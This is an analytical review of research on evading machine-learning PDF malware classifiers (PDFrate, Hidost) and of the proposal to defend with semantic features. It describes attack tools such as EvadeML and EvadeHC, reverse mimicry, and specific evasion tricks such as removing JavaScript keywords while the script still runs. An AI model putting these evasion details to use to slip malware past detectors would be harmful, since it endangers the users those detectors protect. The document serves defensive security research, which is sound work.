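# Semantic file features as a defence against malware that evades classifiers

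## The proposal and the concepts needed to judge it

A malware classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort files into malicious and benign. Unlike a traditional antivirus signature, which matches byte patterns from known malware, a classifier can flag a file that nobody has seen before. It relies on whatever measurable properties separated the two groups in its training examples, and an attacker can often change those properties without touching the part of the file that does the harm. Semantic file features are a proposed remedy. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) suggested in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that classifiers should be based on a deeper analysis of the file, so that an attacker who alters the measured properties also breaks the attack. Their case study was PDF files, and most of the later argument has also been about PDFs.

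### From a file to a score

Most learning algorithms cannot process a file directly. A separate program first extracts features, which are measured properties such as the file's size or number of pages, and writes their values as a list of numbers in a fixed order. This list is called the feature vector. During training, the algorithm receives many labelled vectors and fits a function that turns a vector into a score. Files that score above a chosen threshold count as malicious. Two files with the same vector always get the same score, even if they differ in ways the features don't measure.

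Developers usually test a classifier on labelled files that they held back from training, and accuracy above 99% is common. That accuracy carries over to future files only if they resemble the test set, and attackers work to make sure they don't. Xu and colleagues also worry that malicious and benign samples differ in many ways unrelated to harm. Malicious PDFs, for instance, seldom contain any text, so most contain no fonts, and a classifier trained on them learns to treat the absence of fonts as a sign of malice. An attacker can easily add a font. A surface feature is a property like this one, which can change without affecting what the file does. Evasion means changing a malicious file until the classifier labels it benign, while the file still does its harm.

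### Inside a PDF

A PDF has four parts. The header gives the format version, and the body holds the objects that make up the document. A cross-reference table lists where each object sits, and a trailer at the end tells the reading program where to find that table and the root object. Some objects are simple values such as numbers and strings. Others are dictionaries, sets of named entries, and an entry may contain another object or point to one elsewhere in the file. Following the entries down from the root gives a tree. (Strictly it is a graph with loops, since pages also point back up to their parents.)

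Xu and colleagues draw a minimal PDF with three numbered objects. Object 1 is the root, called the catalog. Its entry /Pages points to object 2, which lists the document's pages, and object 3 is the only page, with its dimensions and resources. The catalog also has an entry /OpenAction, which specifies what the reading program does when someone opens the file. Inside it, /S marks the action as JavaScript and /JS holds the script, which in this harmless case displays the word "hello". In a typical malicious PDF, the script instead exploits a flaw in the reading program, and the page, its size and its resources can stay the same.

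An object's structural path is the chain of names from the root to that object. In the example, /Root/OpenAction/JS leads to the script and /Root/Pages/Count leads to the number of pages.

### PDFrate and Hidost

The 2016 proposal grew out of attacks on two PDF classifiers that work differently. PDFrate, which Smutz and Stavrou (2012) introduced in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, does hardly any parsing. It searches the raw bytes for patterns and computes features from them, such as the number of /Font markers, the number of /JavaScript markers, the number of lower-case letters in the title, and the position of the last page box in the file. It uses 202 features, and Smutz and Stavrou's technical report of the same title documents 135 of them. The feature vector goes to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of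 the training data, and the score is the fraction of trees that output "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou compared their features to the network traits that spam filters use, which are not malicious in themselves but tend to accompany malicious activity.

Hidost dispenses with counts and metadata and takes only the tree. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, extracted every structural path from 658,763 PDFs, found more than nine million different ones, and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Each feature is 1 if the path is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier is a support vector machine, which places a boundary between the two classes and scores a file by its distance from that boundary. With the radial basis function kernel that Šrndić and Laskov chose, the boundary can curve. (The name needs care: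 Šrndić later called this system SL2013 and kept "Hidost" for a successor with a reworked feature set, while many papers call both Hidost. Hidost 2013 is the version with 6,087 paths.)

Hidost 2013 detected 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files in cross-validation, but it did worse in a ten-week trial on newly submitted files, even with weekly retraining. Its detection rate over the whole period was 87.14%, against 92.81% for the best antivirus engine, although Hidost came first in seven of the ten weeks. Much of the shortfall came from one week, when 1,842 files arrived that differed byte by byte but had identical trees. The classifier therefore saw them all as a single point, which lay just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that one source had generated the files automatically. Retraining fixed the problem in the following weeks, but cross-validation had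 not revealed it.

The Hidost paper matters here because it claims that the classifier resists deliberate evasion. It argues that an attacker can't easily remove the telltale paths, since that may break the attack, and that adding benign content may not be enough. Its test copied all the features of the file that the classifier rated most confidently as benign into the vectors of 5,000 malicious test files. The number of missed files rose from 28 to 30, an increase of 0.04 percentage points (the paper prints 0.025%). The paper describes this as the result of the strongest mimicry attack conceivable.

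Two things about this test weaken the claim. First, the attacker could only add content. Šrndić and Laskov thought removing content would be much harder, but conceded that they could not show it was impossible. Second, when they ran the same attack on a support vector machine that used the same structural paths but had a straight boundary, its accuracy fell to about 50%. If the features had been hard to exploit, both classifiers should have stayed accurate. Šrndić and Laskov also concluded that the resistance must come from the curved boundary, but said they had no rigorous explanation for it.

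### What Xu, Qi and Evans proposed

Xu and colleagues then built an automatic search that found evasive, working versions of all 500 malicious files they tried, against both classifiers. They also discussed several defences. Hiding the classifier's scores or adding noise to them would hamper their search, but files that evade one classifier sometimes evade another. Retraining on evasive files takes a lot of resources and lets attackers poison the training data. Collecting more data cannot help much, because nobody can collect future malware.

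Xu and colleagues make the proposal in one paragraph, headed "Selecting Robust Features". They say that the obvious step, dropping the features that the attacks had manipulated, would probably mean dropping all the features these two classifiers use. They write that "it would be very surprising if superficial features were found" that could support robust classification, and that to resist sophisticated attackers "it seems necessary to use deeper features". These would depend on "higher-level semantic analysis of the input file" and be "difficult to change without disrupting the malicious behavior".

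This packs together three claims that can fail separately.

The claim about surface features is a hedged prediction that generalises from two classifiers to all features of this kind. Showing that an attacker can change each feature singly does not prove that he can change enough of them together to cross the classifier's boundary, because that also depends on how the classifier combines them. A classifier that used surface features and survived serious attack would refute the prediction.

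The claim that deeper features need semantic analysis suggests where to look for them, but the paragraph doesn't define semantic analysis or name any feature it would produce. Program analysis has a usable definition. *Mind the Gap* (Smith, Carbajal and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the data that researchers use to train malware classifiers, explains that syntax concerns which expressions a language allows, and semantics concerns the effect of executing them. The survey covers executable programs and found that most features in use were syntactic because those are easier to extract. Richer descriptions exist, such as the control flow graph, which shows which block of a program's code can follow which. But Smith and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm generally needs a vector as input, and converting the graph into one tends to lose the meaning that made it attractive. Records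 of a program's behaviour in a test run have the same problem, so a feature derived from semantic analysis can still reach the classifier as just a count.

The whole defence depends on a further claim, that changing semantic features disrupts the attack. A feature can be semantic without having this property. For example, a feature might record that a document runs a script on opening. This describes what the file does, but an attacker who can trigger the same script in another way can remove the feature and keep the harm. Conversely, an attack may happen to need a shallow feature. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) later called a feature conserved if changing it on its own always breaks the malicious behaviour. Whether semantic features are usually conserved is an empirical question, and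 the 2016 paper offers no evidence on it. Xu and colleagues set out to assess how easily attackers could evade existing classifiers, and did not build a classifier of the kind they recommended.

### Structural features and semantic features

Šrndić and Laskov describe Hidost as detecting side effects that malicious content leaves in a PDF's logical structure. They write in the same passage that this structure conveys much of the document's semantics, but an attacker may be able to remove the side effects, so it is doubtful that Hidost counts as a first attempt at the proposal.

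The path /Metadata, which leads to information about the document, illustrates the problem. Its presence was among Hidost's strongest indicators that a file was benign. Šrndić and Laskov supposed that attackers leave metadata out to keep their files small. Xu and colleagues attributed its absence to attackers writing files by hand, whereas ordinary software inserts metadata automatically. On either explanation, attackers omit metadata out of habit. Adding a metadata object does not change the script or its trigger, so this feature is both structural and a surface feature.

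/OpenAction/JS looks more promising. Deleting it from the small example stops the script from running when the file opens. But the paths that Šrndić and Laskov found most typical of malicious files include several other places where a script can be stored, among them /Names/JavaScript and the XFA forms under /AcroForm. An attacker may be able to move the script, which would replace one path with another in the classifier's input. The attack needs some route from opening the file to running the code, and no single one of the 6,087 features represents whether any such route exists.

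Attackers can also start with a benign document and insert malicious content into it, so that most of the structure is that of an ordinary file. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) called this technique reverse mimicry and reported that it easily defeated detectors that relied on structure.

### What a fair test has to report

In the Hidost experiment with 28 and 30 missed files, Šrndić and Laskov edited feature vectors and never produced a PDF. Tong and colleagues call this a feature-space attack and contrast it with a realizable attack, which changes the file itself. In their notation, $e$ is a malicious file, $\phi$ the procedure that extracts its features, and $h$ the classifier. A realizable attack has to find another file $e'$ such that $h(\phi(e'))$ is "benign" and $e'$ still does the harm. A feature-space attack starts from the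 vector $x = \phi(e)$ and looks for any vector $x'$ that $h$ labels benign, usually while keeping some measure of the distance between $x$ and $x'$ small. This distance is a poor substitute for the requirement that the file still work. Inserting many instructions that do nothing changes the vector a lot without affecting the attack, and removing one JavaScript tag may disable the attack while barely changing the vector.

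Feature-space results can therefore overstate or understate what an attacker can do. An experiment may count impossible files, such as one that has gained an object and become smaller with no other change, or it may rule out changes that real attackers can make, as happened with Hidost. The remedy is simple but laborious, since the experimenter has to build the altered files and run them in a sandbox (an isolated machine) to see whether the original malicious behaviour still occurs.

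A test also needs an adaptive attack, one that its designers aimed or tuned at the particular defence. Tong and colleagues put this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender picks the classifier $h$ that solves

$$\max_h \; u(h;\, O(h; D)),$$

where $D$ is the data, $O$ the attack and $u$ whatever the defender wants to maximise, such as accuracy after the attack. The important detail is that $h$ appears inside $O$. Change the classifier, and the attack changes with it.

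An early PDFrate experiment shows why a defence should be tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Smutz and Stavrou took the six features that mattered most to their classifier and, in the vectors of malicious files, replaced the values with random ones typical of benign files. The error rate rose from 0.12% to 23.30%, and faking the font count alone raised it to 13.61%. As a defence, they altered the same six features in part of the malicious training data so that the classifier would rely on them less. Altering 1% of that data reduced the error under attack from 25.68% (the undefended figure in this run) to 1.17%, and altering half of it reduced the error to 0.16%. However, the test repeated the attack on the six features that the classifier had just been trained to rely on less, whereas an adaptive attacker would have looked for the features that mattered after retraining.

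Most papers report evasion robustness, the share of malicious test files for which a given attack fails to find an evasive version. Each figure applies only to one attack with one budget of time and tries. Xu and colleagues note that their search can prove a classifier weak but not strong, because a skilled person might find changes that a random search misses. A measured robustness of 90% therefore means that an attacker can evade the classifier with at least a tenth of the files.

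A classifier can also achieve high robustness by raising many false alarms. One that calls every file malicious cannot be evaded, so evaluations need to report the false positive rate, the share of benign files wrongly flagged, and readers need to consider it alongside how rare malware is. In a test on 100,000 documents from a university network, PDFrate at one threshold caught all 295 malicious files and wrongly flagged 192 of the 99,705 benign ones. The false positive rate was only 0.19%, but because malware was rare, about two in five alarms were false. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 21 but missed 18 malicious files. Reporting errors matter at this scale. The introduction of the Hidost paper gives a false positive rate of 0.0001%, but the results table shows 10 false alarms among some 90,000 benign files, or about 0.011%, which is roughly a hundred times as high.

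Finally, a defence can reduce accuracy on undisguised files. In the PDFrate experiment, the error on the original, unattacked data rose from 0.13% to 0.34% when Smutz and Stavrou altered half of the malicious training data, and to 2.14% when they altered all of it. Altering all of it instead of half reduced the error under attack only from 0.16% to 0.12%.

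## Automated attack experiments on PDF classifiers

Other researchers, like Šrndić and Laskov, tested classifiers on edited feature vectors instead of real files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) lists eleven studies that attacked PDF malware detectors, and in four of them the researchers never produced an altered file. Only one of the attacks, a program by Xu and colleagues called EvadeML, removed objects from PDFs as well as adding them. Xu and colleagues based their proposal for deeper features on its results.

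### How EvadeML searches

EvadeML starts from a malicious PDF that the target classifier detects (the seed) and parses it into a tree of objects. It then makes 48 variants by random mutation. Each object has a 10% chance of being mutated, and EvadeML is equally likely to delete it, replace it with another object, or insert another object after it. The new objects come from three benign PDFs that the target classifiers scored especially low.

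The classifier then scores each variant, and this score is all the attacker learns from it. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or the training data, and knows only roughly what kind of features the classifier uses. A sandboxed virtual machine also opens each variant in Adobe Reader 8.1.1 and records its network activity. If the variant looks up the same hosts and requests the same web addresses as the seed, the malicious behaviour has survived. Xu and colleagues also tried tools that look for malicious code without opening the file in a real reader, but these accepted many variants that still contained the code even though it no longer ran.

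The two results combine into a fitness value. For PDFrate, whose threshold is 0.5, it is

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - \text{PDFrate}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ still behaves maliciously} \\ \text{the lowest possible value} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hidost 2013 gives malicious files a positive score, so the fitness of a working variant is its score with the sign reversed. A variant with positive fitness is evasive, and the search stops when it finds one. Otherwise, the program mutates the fittest variants again. It replaces broken variants with the seed, the best variant so far or the best one of the previous generation, because further random changes would hardly ever repair them. If no variant succeeds, the search stops after 20 generations, or roughly a thousand variants.

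EvadeML also stores the mutation sequences that worked and tries them on later seeds. This saves a lot of time, but successes on different files can share the same mutations, so 500 successes are not independent of each other.

### The choice of 500 files

Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public malware archive. An analysis tool found network code in 9,688 of them, but only 1,414 used the network when opened in the sandbox's virtual machine, and the rest were excluded. Xu and colleagues attribute the low number to an imperfect simulation of the network and to malware that may recognise a sandbox and stay inactive. They lost another 30 files that broke or proved to be duplicates when the parser took them apart and reassembled them. Of the remaining 1,384, PDFrate detected 1,378 and Hidost 2013 only 502. The 500 files that both classifiers detected became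 the seeds.

The set is less varied than its size suggests, because all 500 files exploit one of two old flaws in Adobe's reader. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists one flaw under 2007 (333 files) and the other under 2009 (167 files). All the files contact a server. They also all still work after repacking, which rules out files whose malformed structure the parser couldn't handle.

Xu and colleagues argue that the selection of files doesn't affect the success rate as long as the criteria are unrelated to how easily a file evades detection. That is reasonable for the files that failed in the sandbox, since a real attacker would build a test to suit his own malware. It is less convincing for the kinds of exploit, because the experiment covered only two, both script-based. The survey by Maiorca and colleagues also lists exploits that work through an embedded image or font, and files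 with these exploits might tolerate fewer changes to their contents.

### Results, and a correction

On one desktop computer, EvadeML needed a little under six days to find working, evasive versions of all 500 files against PDFrate, or about 16 minutes per file, and around two days against Hidost 2013, or 5 minutes per file. The sandbox used up most of that time. (For PDFrate, Xu and colleagues attacked a reimplementation with the 135 documented features and left alone the online service, which Šrndić and Laskov had attacked in 2014.)

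Inserting a single page object got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate, and 15 fairly short sequences of mutations were enough for 400. The other 100 files needed sequences of 48 to 354 mutations. Most of these were files that PDFrate had classified as malicious with high confidence.

Against Hidost 2013, EvadeML produced 2,859 evasive variants. Of these, 761 differed from their seeds only by added features, 21 only by removed features, and 2,077 by both. The 761 are directly relevant to the Hidost paper's claim of robustness, which rested on a mimicry test that also only added features. The outcomes probably differed because the mimicry test made one fixed change to every vector, while EvadeML tried many combinations of changes, guided by the classifier's score. A curved decision boundary may stop a single large change but still leave evasive variants that a search can find.

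The Hidost results need a correction. Before retraining the classifier with EvadeML, Tong and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the files as a baseline and measured an evasion robustness of 16%, not 0%. They found that a bug in EvadeML's feature extraction had made the program evaluate files on the wrong feature vectors. The public code now includes a fix. They had also trained their own copy of the classifier on different data, so the bug may not explain the whole difference.

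An attack that works on 84% of files is still highly effective. But the bug could affect any count that relies on Hidost's scores, including the 761 variants with additions only. It might also explain why Hidost recognised only 502 of 1,384 files during the selection, although it had missed almost nothing in cross-validation. Tong and colleagues don't discuss either figure in their footnote on the bug. For PDFrate, they found 2% robustness, close to the original result, although they used a support vector machine instead of the random forest.

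### Fonts and JavaScript keywords

Xu and colleagues examine in detail how one malicious PDF evaded PDFrate. The original file scored 0.998, almost the maximum. EvadeML inserted several page objects from a benign document, which lowered the score to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, without changing the malicious behaviour.

Adding pages changes many features at once. To find out which ones mattered, Xu and colleagues changed the seed's feature values to those of the evasive file, one at a time, and measured how far the score fell. They then changed the evasive file's values back, one at a time, and measured how far the score rose. The table lists five of the 25 features that changed.

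| Feature | Seed | Evasive file | Fall in score when only this changes | Rise in score when only this is reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 70 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| Objects | 11 | 230 | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Streams (blocks of data) | 4 | 74 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| File size in bytes | 36,028 | 503,739 | −0.001 | 0.005 |
| Pages | 1 | 68 | −0.004 | 0.004 |

The fonts that came with the pages mattered most, while the number of pages made almost no difference. Resetting the font count to zero in the evasive vector brings the score back up to about 0.82, which is clearly malicious. Raising it to 70 in the seed's vector lowers the score only to 0.884, so the fonts were necessary for this evasion but not sufficient.

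PDFrate relies on the font count because of an accident in its training data. Xu and colleagues think the people who wrote the malicious samples were too lazy to add any text. The labelled examples could not show that the missing fonts were a habit of the attackers rather than a requirement of the malware, and more samples from the same attackers would have had the same pattern.

Attackers can add fonts, as expected, but they can also lower PDFrate's count of /JavaScript markers, which is more surprising because most PDF attacks need a script. The count fell in 10,728 of the 16,985 variants that evaded PDFrate. This was possible because the feature counts a keyword that is supposed to label a script, and the PDF reader that these attacks targeted runs the script even if the label is missing. Hidost 2013 had a similar weakness. EvadeML could delete an entry that records a script's length,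 which removed a structural path typical of malware without stopping the script.

The attack depends on the PDF reader running some code, and a keyword is only a convention that usually accompanies that code. A feature that an attacker couldn't lower in this way would have to be based on the PDF reader's actual rules for what it executes, including its tolerance for files that break the specification. This would take much more work than counting keywords, and it gives some idea of what "deeper" would have to mean in practice.

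Xu and colleagues conclude that all the features of both classifiers are probably easy to manipulate, but they demonstrated this only for some. EvadeML changed 68 of the 135 PDFrate features, and across all the Hidost variants it added 24 different structural paths and removed 19, out of 6,087. Xu and colleagues point out that the unchanged features aren't necessarily robust, because the search stops as soon as it succeeds. Their conclusion about those features is a plausible extrapolation.

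### Hiding the score

Xu and colleagues doubted that hiding the score would protect a classifier for long, because an attacker can practise on another classifier. They tested this with their existing variants. For 388 of the 500 seeds, variants made to evade Hidost 2013 also evaded PDFrate, but variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only 2. Evading Hidost requires changing the document's tree, which also changes many of PDFrate's counts, whereas changing the counts can leave the structural paths almost unchanged.

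Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, removed the score altogether. They imagine an attacker who emails infected attachments to his own account and sees only whether the mail provider accepts or rejects them. Their program, EvadeHC, works out its own measure of progress. It applies a long series of random changes to a malicious file and looks for two points in the series:

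- $m$, the number of changes after which the file no longer does its harm;
- $r$, the number of changes after which the classifier accepts it.

The file usually breaks, at step $m$, before the classifier accepts it, at step $r$. One file that Dang and colleagues examined typically broke after 42 changes, and Hidost accepted it only after 60. If $r$ is smaller than $m$, the version at step $r$ is evasive, because it still works and the classifier accepts it. EvadeHC gives each series of changes the score $m - r$. In every round it tries 20 series, keeps the five with the highest scores, and starts new series from three quarters of the way to each one's breaking point. Dang and colleagues assume that a broken file stays broken and an accepted file stays accepted, so EvadeHC can find both points by repeatedly halving the range instead of testing every step.

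EvadeHC found evasive versions of the same 500 files against both classifiers. It usually needed three to six rounds against PDFrate, and at most 11 rounds for 95% of the files against Hidost. It isn't clear whether Dang and colleagues' Hidost code shared EvadeML's extraction bug. They also compared EvadeHC with EvadeML on classifiers with stricter thresholds, with about 2,500 queries to the classifier per file. For this comparison they switched off EvadeML's reuse of earlier mutation sequences, since EvadeHC has nothing similar. The table shows each attack's success rate.

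| Classifier and threshold | EvadeHC (accept or reject only) | EvadeML (sees the score) |
|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 67% | 52% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 86% | 72% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62% | 50% |

EvadeHC did better than EvadeML despite having less information. Dang and colleagues suspect that this is because EvadeHC makes more use of the sandbox. EvadeML uses it only to check whether a variant works, while EvadeHC also uses it to measure how many more changes the file can take before it stops working. The researchers add that the score of a classifier that can be fooled is not a very reliable guide.

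Hiding the score is thus a weak defence on its own. The stricter thresholds did more, but they also flag more benign files, which this test did not measure. Dang and colleagues cite Smutz and Stavrou's finding that PDFrate's accuracy hardly changes for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, but they have no such figure for Hidost. They also suggest that, because the attack typically needs hundreds of queries, a classifier could remember submissions and look for long runs of similar files. This can help only if the attacker has to query the defended system, and the 388 files show that he may not have to.

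### Reverse mimicry

EvadeML and EvadeHC both begin with a malicious file and gradually make it look benign. Reverse mimicry, which Maiorca and colleagues introduced in 2013, starts from a benign document instead. The attacker does not need to query the classifier, see its scores or know anything about it. Xu and colleagues object that the attack requires manual work and suits only simple payloads.

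Maiorca and Biggio (2017), in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*, tested it on a larger scale. They hid three kinds of payload (a script, another PDF and an executable program) in 500 benign documents each and ran several detectors on the resulting 1,500 files. PDFrate and Hidost were good at detecting the embedded programs, which add telltale keywords to the file. They had trouble with the scripts, because harmless PDFs often contain scripts too and structural features can't distinguish harmless code from malicious code. Only Slayer NEO could handle embedded PDFs, because it extracts an embedded file and analyses it separately, so the benign document around it doesn't affect the result.

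Of the 500 files with embedded scripts that Tong and colleagues opened in their sandbox, only 376 behaved maliciously. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes a similar attempt that moved suspicious objects from many malicious files into a benign one, which yielded 250 working files. Some payloads stopped working because they depended on other objects that the analysis tool had not identified. So at least some attacks depend on parts of the file outside the script, and a defender could look for features there.

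### Why these attacks do not test semantic features

Two accurate classifiers failed because attackers could change the features they measured, but some classifiers with surface features withstand EvadeML. Tong and colleagues later reduced each PDFrate feature to a yes-or-no value, such as whether a file has any fonts, and EvadeML then could not get any test file past the classifier. An attacker can still add a font to a PDF, so the outcome depends on the encoding and the classifier as well as the features.

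The experiments provide even less evidence about semantic features as a remedy. Neither PDFrate nor Hidost analyses what a script does. EvadeML deletes, inserts and replaces whole objects but never rewrites the code inside them, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to mutate the script instead to evade a classifier of JavaScript. If EvadeML failed to evade a classifier built on semantic features, this would prove very little, because the attack would be changing parts of the file that the classifier ignores. A meaningful test would need mutations that alter the code but preserve its effect.

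*SAFE-PDF* (2018) comes closer to the proposal, describing a detector that analyses a script's behaviour without running it. The detector recognised the payload in reverse mimicry files, even when the files also used tricks to confuse PDF parsers. Some of those tricks alone got malicious files past Hidost. SAFE-PDF's result fits Xu and colleagues' reasoning, since the pages around a script don't affect what it does. But other researchers had designed these files to defeat other kinds of detector, so this was not an adaptive attack on SAFE-PDF. An attacker who knew about SAFE-PDF could rewrite the script or use a payload that isn't a script.

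According to Xu and colleagues, early PDF classifiers focused on embedded JavaScript, and researchers turned to structural features because some attacks use no JavaScript and attackers had found many ways to hide it. A semantic classifier would have to deal with both problems again.

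## Mathematical results on features that resist change

Xu and colleagues asked for features that are hard to change without disrupting the attack. In the strictest form of this request, a feature with value $\phi(z)$ on a file $z$ must satisfy $\phi(z) = \phi(z')$ whenever $z$ and $z'$ behave in the same way. An attacker who preserves a file's behaviour then preserves the feature too. EvadeML showed that PDFrate's font count is far from this ideal. An ideal feature must also differ between at least some files that behave differently, because a feature that equals 1 on every file meets the first condition but is useless.

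Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, define a looser version called detection robustness. They assume an oracle, a procedure that always answers correctly whether two files have the same functionality. In practice, a malware analyst or a sandbox stands in for it. A function $C$ measures the distance between two feature vectors. For two files $z$ and $z'$ that differ a lot but have the same functionality, detection robustness requires

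$$\mathbb{P}\big(C(\phi(z), \phi(z')) \le \epsilon\big) > 1 - \eta,$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are small. The features thus have to be similar with high probability, but not always identical. The classifier must then give the same label to any two vectors within $\epsilon$ of each other. (The survey's formula for this second requirement has both vectors scoring as malicious, which would force the classifier to flag every file, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

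In this scheme, EvadeML, EvadeHC and reverse mimicry all count as attacks on detection robustness, because they produce files that behave like malware but have very different features. The words "with high probability" are a weak point, because the definition does not specify how the files are drawn and an attacker looks for exceptions. If only 1% of altered versions had features far from the original's, a search through a thousand versions would still find about ten, and the attacker needs just one that the classifier accepts.

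### Why no program can compute the ideal feature

The oracle has to be assumed because no program can do what it does for every file. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. So if a feature depends only on a file's behaviour and a program can compute it for every file, it has the same value on every file.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases. Suppose that $\phi$ is a computable feature that depends only on behaviour and is not constant. Let $n$ be a program that runs forever and does nothing. Since $\phi$ is not constant, some program $a$ has $\phi(a) \ne \phi(n)$. Now take any program $p$ and build a program $q$ that first runs $p$ without showing any output and then does whatever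 $a$ does. If $p$ finishes, $q$ behaves like $a$, so $\phi(q) = \phi(a)$. If $p$ never finishes, $q$ behaves like $n$, so $\phi(q) = \phi(n)$. Computing $\phi(q)$ would therefore determine whether any given $p$ finishes, which is impossible.

Fred Cohen, an early researcher of computer viruses, argued in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that no detector can always determine correctly whether a program is a virus. Given any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus", so either answer would be wrong.

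These results apply to PDFs because a PDF can contain scripts in a general programming language. But they show only that each detector fails on some possible programs. Cohen's program is contrived, and so is a program that waits for a calculation that may never end. Real malware has to do its harm within a reasonable time, and a sandbox can test whether it does so within ten minutes on one machine with one input. But the victim's machine may differ from the sandbox, and malware can check where it is running.

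A mail filter can also reject any attachment that it cannot prove harmless. Neither theorem rules this out, but the filter would block some benign files. If, for illustration, 2% of benign documents contained code that the filter could not analyse, it would have wrongly rejected about 2,000 documents in the PDFrate university test. That is roughly ten times as many false alarms as PDFrate raised at the threshold that caught all the malware. Whether that is acceptable depends on the setting. An organisation that never exchanges documents containing scripts could block them all, although it would still have to find every place from which a PDF reader might run a script.

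Undecidability limits attackers less than defenders. An attacker only has to produce one equivalent file, and he can do this with changes that preserve behaviour by construction, such as adding code that never runs. He does not need to determine whether two arbitrary files are equivalent.

### Detecting malware by what its code does

Computer scientists have long used approximations that cover only some behaviour-preserving changes. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues described malicious behaviour with templates, which are short sequences of instructions with variables in place of particular registers and memory locations. A template might describe a loop that decodes hidden data and then runs the result. The detector looks for a part of the program that has the same effect as the template, regardless of which registers the attacker uses or how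 many irrelevant instructions he inserts.

Whether a program matches a template is again undecidable in general, so the detector uses an approximate method. A template match is still a good example of a semantic feature. It is a yes-or-no value that depends on what the code does, so renaming a register does not change it. However, a person must first decide which behaviours are worth a template.

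In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2007), Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues worked out what such a detector can guarantee. They considered a fixed class of obfuscations, which are changes that disguise code but preserve what it does. A detector is complete for this class if it recognises malware after every obfuscation in the class, so it has no false negatives. It is sound if it flags a program only when the program contains the malware or an obfuscated version of it, so it has no false positives. Each property is easy to achieve alone, by flagging everything or nothing. They proved that the 2005 detector is complete for several common obfuscations.

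The proof establishes completeness only for this class, reordered code, and does not cover other obfuscations. It also treats the supporting analyses as oracles, which means it assumes their results are correct. A detector has to recover a program's instructions and control flow graph before it can compare effects, and an error at this stage can hide the code it is looking for.

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda attacked this stage in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007). They replaced ordinary constants with calculations that always give the same result, but one that is hard to find by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. If a program calculates the address of its next instruction in this way, an analysis tool cannot easily determine which code follows which. The same trick hides which data the code reads and writes. Programs disguised like this evaded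 detectors based on semantics. The three also showed how to build the calculations from logical formulas, so that finding the constant can be as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution. This problem is decidable but NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

The analysis in their result is possible, unlike the one in Cohen's, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Attackers can exploit this without finding any of Cohen's paradoxical programs. The disguise, however, does not protect the malware from a sandbox, because the processor computes the constant when the program runs. A defender could also treat the disguise itself as suspicious, but this would again produce false positives, because some legitimate software hides its code to deter copying.

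### What a realizable attack must satisfy

Since neither side can test equivalence in general, experiments need a workable substitute. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, provide one as part of a formal account of realizable attacks. An attacker applies a sequence of changes $T$ to a file $z$, and the result $T(z)$ has to satisfy four constraints:

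- The changes must be available to the attacker. He may be able to add code automatically, for example, but not remove it.
- The file must keep the relevant behaviour. Because equivalence is undecidable, this means passing a chosen set of tests.
- The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it, which usually requires human judgement.
- The evasion must survive preprocessing, the cleaning that a defender may carry out before classification, such as removing code that never runs.

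The tests determine what "the same behaviour" means in an experiment. *Trustworthy ML… for Systems Security* (Cavallaro, 2022) gives examples such as whether the program crashes, still contacts its command server or still encrypts the user's files. EvadeML's network check is a test of this kind. A file can pass it and still have lost some other function, so a file that counts as a success under one set of tests may fail a stricter set.

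Looking plausible matters less for malware than for doctored images. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out that the victim never looks at a program's binary content, so even very large changes don't make the malware less useful. Guarantees against small perturbations, common in image research, therefore transfer poorly to malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues mention PDFrate's font count as a feature that is easy for attackers to exploit but also easy for defenders to neutralise through preprocessing. Their formal condition for an attack to survive preprocessing is that the attacker's altered file remains unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs, because a file that loses some of its padding may still evade the classifier.

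Changing one feature in a working file often changes others. If an attacker wants a program to contain a certain call to the operating system, he also has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features. Suppose that the original vector is $x$ and the attacker wants to alter it by $\delta$. The file he actually obtains has the vector

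$$\phi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. (This $\eta$ has nothing to do with the probability in Li and colleagues' definition.) If someone pasted pages into a PDF just to raise the font count, the growth in file size would be a side effect. Side effects can move the score in either direction, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

The definition of a conserved feature also has a gap. A feature is conserved if changing it alone breaks the attack, but a realizable change rarely affects only one feature. For example, deleting a PDF's only /OpenAction/JS path disables the attack, but moving the script to another trigger removes the same path and keeps the attack working. The definition doesn't cover this move because it changes more than one feature at once.

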